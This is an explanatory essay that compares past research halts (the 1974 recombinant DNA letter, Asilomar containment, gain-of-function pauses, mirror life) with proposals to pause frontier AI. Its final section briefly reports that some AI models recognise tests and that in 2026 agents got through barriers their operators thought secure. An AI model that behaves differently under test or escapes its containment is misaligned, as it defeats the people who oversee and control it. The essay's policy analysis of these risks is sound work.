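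Jeremie Harris thinks a formal treaty with China has no chance, because the Senate would have to ratify it. He and his brother expect an agreement only after an AI accident with a large death toll, and he gives the example of a month-long power cut that kills two million people. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would then negotiate directly and in a hurry. If the brothers are right, the two leaders will have only the verification tools that exist by then. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked the government to help develop such tools before anyone agrees to slow down.

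## Earlier halts of research over unknown hazards

In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments because nobody could predict what the results might do outside the laboratory. Most of the work resumed seven months later under strict precautions, which the US government relaxed over several years. Of all earlier halts, this one is the closest parallel to halting AI research over unknown failure modes. It ended because scientists found safeguards that did not depend on knowing what would go wrong.

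### The letter of 1974

The experiments used recombinant DNA, a technique then about two years old. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes how it works. A biologist cuts open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA from a bacterium, joins a piece of DNA from another species to it, and puts the loop back into a bacterium. When the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign DNA too. The bacterium usually gains at most one gene on top of the thousands it already has, so it is still almost entirely a bacterium.

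The usual host was the bacterium *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had already given up a plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he was shocked to learn that other scientists were requesting plasmids for the same purpose.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

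- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

The 11 signatories asked colleagues only to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped develop the technique.

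In "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" (1974), Paul Berg and his colleagues admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that other scientists might have to abandon worthwhile experiments. But they had more than a general sense that many things could go wrong, because they could name a route by which harm might spread, from a laboratory strain to the bacteria in people's intestines and on to other species. They did not know what the new molecules would do once they spread.

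The letter asked scientists to wait until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Either would be enough to end the halt, and the second did not require anyone to find out what the hazards were. The signatories asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to oversee experiments on the dangers and draw up guidelines, and they asked for an international meeting early the next year. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as the first in the history of science and "universally observed".

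### Matching the barrier to the risk

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether the halt should continue. They still disagreed about how dangerous the experiments were. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that they nonetheless agreed most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers.

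Their main principle was that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. At the lowest of their four levels, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered whenever they left, and filtered or burned the exhaust air. Berg and his co-authors expected some of their estimates to be wrong and wrote that "no set of containment procedures can anticipate all situations". They therefore wanted standards to start high and change as people learned more.

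The conference settled on a second barrier, which was to alter bacteria so that they would hardly survive outside a laboratory. Talbot gives the examples of making them depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature and making them sensitive to sunlight and to bile acids in the gut. If such a bacterium escaped, it would probably die before its foreign gene could do any harm, whatever that gene did.

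As a hypothetical example of using two barriers, suppose that bacteria escape containment in one experiment in 1,000, and that a weakened strain establishes itself outside after one escape in 10,000. The chance of both happening in a given experiment is one in ten million. Multiplying the probabilities is reasonable here because a worker's carelessness does not affect whether the weakened strain can survive sunlight. This reasoning would fail if workers sometimes used ordinary bacteria by mistake, since the second barrier would then be missing. Berg and his co-authors insisted that scientists rigorously test weakened strains before relying on them.

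The halt ended only in part. The conference asked scientists to keep deferring experiments with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with toxin genes, and batches of more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

### Rules for hazards nobody had seen

NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Its committee had compared three drafts line by line and voted on each item. Fredrickson, then NIH's director, recalls this in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". The guidelines set four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and three of biological containment (EK1 to EK3). They required a particular combination for each permitted type of experiment and prohibited some experiments altogether.

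In its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), the National Institutes of Health conceded that confidence in the rules rested essentially on scientists' judgement. Those scientists believed that dangerous organisms were very unlikely to escape, and that any that did would probably do no serious harm.

A calculation supported the second belief. It assumed that an altered strain grows 10 percent more slowly than its natural relatives, since a foreign gene usually burdens a bacterium. Even if the strain started as 90 percent of the population, it would fall to one in a million after a little over 200 generations, or about nine days at one generation an hour. But NIH acknowledged that a gene for antibiotic resistance, or one that let bacteria live on a new nutrient, could help the altered strain spread.

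NIH issued the guidelines before it had finished the environmental review that American law required. Fredrickson explains that NIH could not wait, because the agreements made at Asilomar 16 months earlier "were losing their hold on the scientists". Everybody observed the voluntary halt, but it probably provided little more time than was needed to write the rules.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, also called for a six-month moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that required the two highest levels of physical containment. It appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the work proceed under NIH's rules with a few extra restrictions,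 and the council agreed.

### How tests loosened the rules

According to Fredrickson, the rules needed revision within six months. Molecular biologists had written them without enough help from experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12 was to cause an epidemic. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it dangerous.

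NIH also planned an experiment to measure the danger directly. Two of its scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, would put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and expose mice to them. Opponents sued to stop the experiment, but a court refused in March 1978. The researchers later found that bacteria carrying the viral DNA were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. If the opponents had won, they would have blocked some of the best evidence on whether their fears were justified. The campaign group Friends of the Earth had separately sued to stop all recombinant DNA research, which would have blocked the same evidence.

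Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, traces how NIH relaxed the rules:

| Effective or published | Main change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Lower containment for many experiments, exemptions for the safest, and a procedure for future changes |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80 percent of studies |
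| November 1980 | Lower physical containment for experiments with other hosts |
| July 1981 | An exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

Two scientists, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, a signer of the 1974 letter, had proposed making the whole code voluntary. NIH's committee instead voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory and to require advance review of certain experiments. Scientists had narrowed the restrictions to a small class of experiments but did not abandon them.

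Talbot reported in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of altered bacterial strains over ten years without anyone demonstrating a hazard. That is good evidence that the original fears were exaggerated, at least for the experiments people did. It is weaker evidence that containment works, because nobody knows whether the barriers would have contained a dangerous organism.

Biologists ended the general halt in 1975 by adopting containment, two years before the Falmouth workshop and even longer before the mouse results. Later tests justified relaxing the containment. If biologists had insisted on proof of safety before resuming, they would have waited much longer, and they could have answered some safety questions only by doing the experiments they had stopped.

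Fredrickson thought the later political reaction had seriously obstructed research, but he didn't regret the original pause. He called uncertainty about risk "a compelling reason for caution" and expected it to arise again in other fields.

### The pause on making viruses more dangerous

The question of halting research arose again over experiments that make viruses deadlier or easier to catch, which critics usually call gain-of-function research. Scientists do these experiments partly to learn which natural mutations to watch for. In 2011, two teams revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting about a year.

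In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or more transmissible through the air. It asked scientists with existing grants to pause such work voluntarily. The government could not stop laboratories abroad, and the funding rule did not apply to privately financed research.

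NIH ended the pause in December 2017, after the Department of Health and Human Services set up expert reviews to weigh the risks and benefits of each proposal. Scientists had known the main hazard all along, that an altered virus might escape and start a pandemic, but they disagreed about how likely that was and whether the knowledge was worth the risk. No experiment had shown that the danger was small, as experiments had for K-12, so research resumed under the new system with the dispute unsettled.

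In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and to suspend it elsewhere until the White House had written a new policy. The policy was due within 120 days, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one. The order revived, in broader form, an earlier pause that officials had lifted after three years. The pause returned partly because many critics had never trusted the procedure officials used to end it.

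### An organism nobody has made

Mirror life is a stronger case for stopping in advance. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things almost always use only one. Natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each molecule. Nobody has made one, and scientists who studied the question in 2024 thought it was at least a decade away.

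In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of these scientists had previously hoped to make mirror cells. Their main concern was that immune systems, which recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, might miss microbes whose molecules are reversed. The viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to attack mirror bacteria. If so, mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment.

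This argument rests on one property that could defeat many defences at once, not on a long list of disasters. The scientists also said that nobody should make mirror bacteria even with built-in weaknesses, rejecting the answer that had ended the halt at Asilomar. Such weaknesses might fail or somebody might remove them, and there would be no reliable way to recover the organisms. The scientists were asking for something close to step 4 of the argument for halting AI, under which dangerous work must not proceed until somebody has shown it is safe.

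Halting work on mirror bacteria would cause little immediate loss, because no company sells them and no patient depends on them. The proposal leaves scientists free to study individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Scientists can also test how immune cells respond to these molecules without creating an organism that could reproduce.

The difficulty is deciding where research towards a whole mirror cell should stop. Scientists discussed the risks at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. One contested step is making a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that builds proteins. It would help chemists make mirror drugs but also remove a major obstacle to making a mirror bacterium. Prohibiting only the finished organism would set a clear limit but might come too late, while an earlier limit would block more useful work.

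### Which halts ended and which lasted

Opponents of an indefinite AI pause often sort earlier moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that became lasting bans. They put the 1974 letter, the 2014 funding pause and a partial 2013 American moratorium on genetic screening in the first group. In the second they put the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests and the restrictions on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit.

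Several of these examples fit badly. The halt on recombinant DNA research ended quickly for most experiments, but a few stayed prohibited for years. The 2014 pause ended and later came back. In the 2013 case, the Food and Drug Administration warned one company, 23andMe, to stop marketing its genetic health test without approval. The warning did not halt a field of research, and the agency began authorising the company's tests in 2015.

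The nuclear example fits worst. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended all their nuclear tests, including underground ones, in 1958. The moratorium collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States soon followed. The lasting ban, agreed by treaty in 1963, was narrower. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground.

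Gene editing gives stronger support to the fear that a halt would become permanent. Since 2015 Congress has used a clause in annual spending laws to prevent the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would create a genetically modified embryo and start a pregnancy. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it. An expiry date is one of the protections proposed against a permanent AI halt, but it has not ended this ban. Britain has shown that a country can make a narrow exception. Since 2015 it has permitted a treatment that replaces faulty mitochondria, small structures in cells with some DNA of their own.

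The reason for a restriction seems to affect how long it lasts. Biologists feared that K-12, a strain of E. coli, might become dangerous, and experiments could test whether it would. Many people object to human cloning or inherited gene editing even if doctors could do it safely. People would support a halt to AI research for both kinds of reason, so evidence of safety might not be enough to end it.

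### How far the comparison with AI goes

Frontier AI research may be easier to halt than recombinant DNA research was in 1974, because fewer organisations do it. Gyges counted perhaps five companies, while recombinant DNA spread to thousands of laboratories within a decade. But many of those laboratories relied on NIH for money, so NIH could enforce its rules by withholding grants. It had no such power over private companies. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, some to extend the rules to industry, and none became law. No public funder has similar influence over frontier AI companies, though control over advanced chips might provide some.

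Commercial stakes are a clearer obstacle to halting AI research. When scientists met at Asilomar, recombinant DNA had no practical applications. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max while under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

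Biotechnology companies accepted some restraint even after money entered the field. Talbot reports that 51 had voluntarily registered their safety committees with NIH by 1983. Some also asked permission to exceed the 10-litre limit to produce insulin and other drugs. But the system they joined was becoming less strict and usually approved requests. An AI company that stopped frontier training, by contrast, would give up the product on which it had staked its future.

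The largest difference is what the barriers have to contain. Bacteria evolve, but they cannot study their laboratory, plan an escape, or behave differently because they are in a test. Scientists could therefore release weakened bacteria into conditions that resembled the outside world, count the survivors, and trust the result. Some AI models recognise tests, and in 2026 agents found ways through barriers that their operators thought were secure. The calculation about slow-growing bacteria also has no reassuring equivalent for AI. An extra gene usually burdens its host, but an extra ability makes an AI system more useful, which gives people a reason to copy it.

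The closest AI counterpart to a weakened bacterium is a narrow system with few permissions. A company that wants a capable general agent can't count on that agent being helpless outside the laboratory. Mirror life is a closer comparison for such an agent, because its critics did not trust engineered weaknesses and saw no way to recover from a failure.

Dangerous AI work is also harder to identify in advance. In 1974 a biologist could tell whether a planned experiment involved a tumour virus or a new resistance to antibiotics. The definition used for the 2014 pause was harder to apply, because it depended on how scientists expected an experiment to change a virus. Classifying AI work is harder still, since a single training run can produce skill in medicine, programming and attacking computers. Computation is easier to measure, but MIRI's proposed limit on it doesn't separate dangerous models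 from harmless ones.

Some dangerous AI work is easier to define, such as the tests of hacking skill that led to most of the incidents of summer 2026. A halt modelled on the 1974 letter could cover only tests that give agents internet access and no filters. It could last until outside experts had tested how well the agents were isolated and somebody could shut them down quickly. Other evaluations and most AI research could continue. People who think superintelligence would defeat any isolation would still want to stop the training that leads to it, but companies could adopt the narrower halt without first agreeing about superintelligence.
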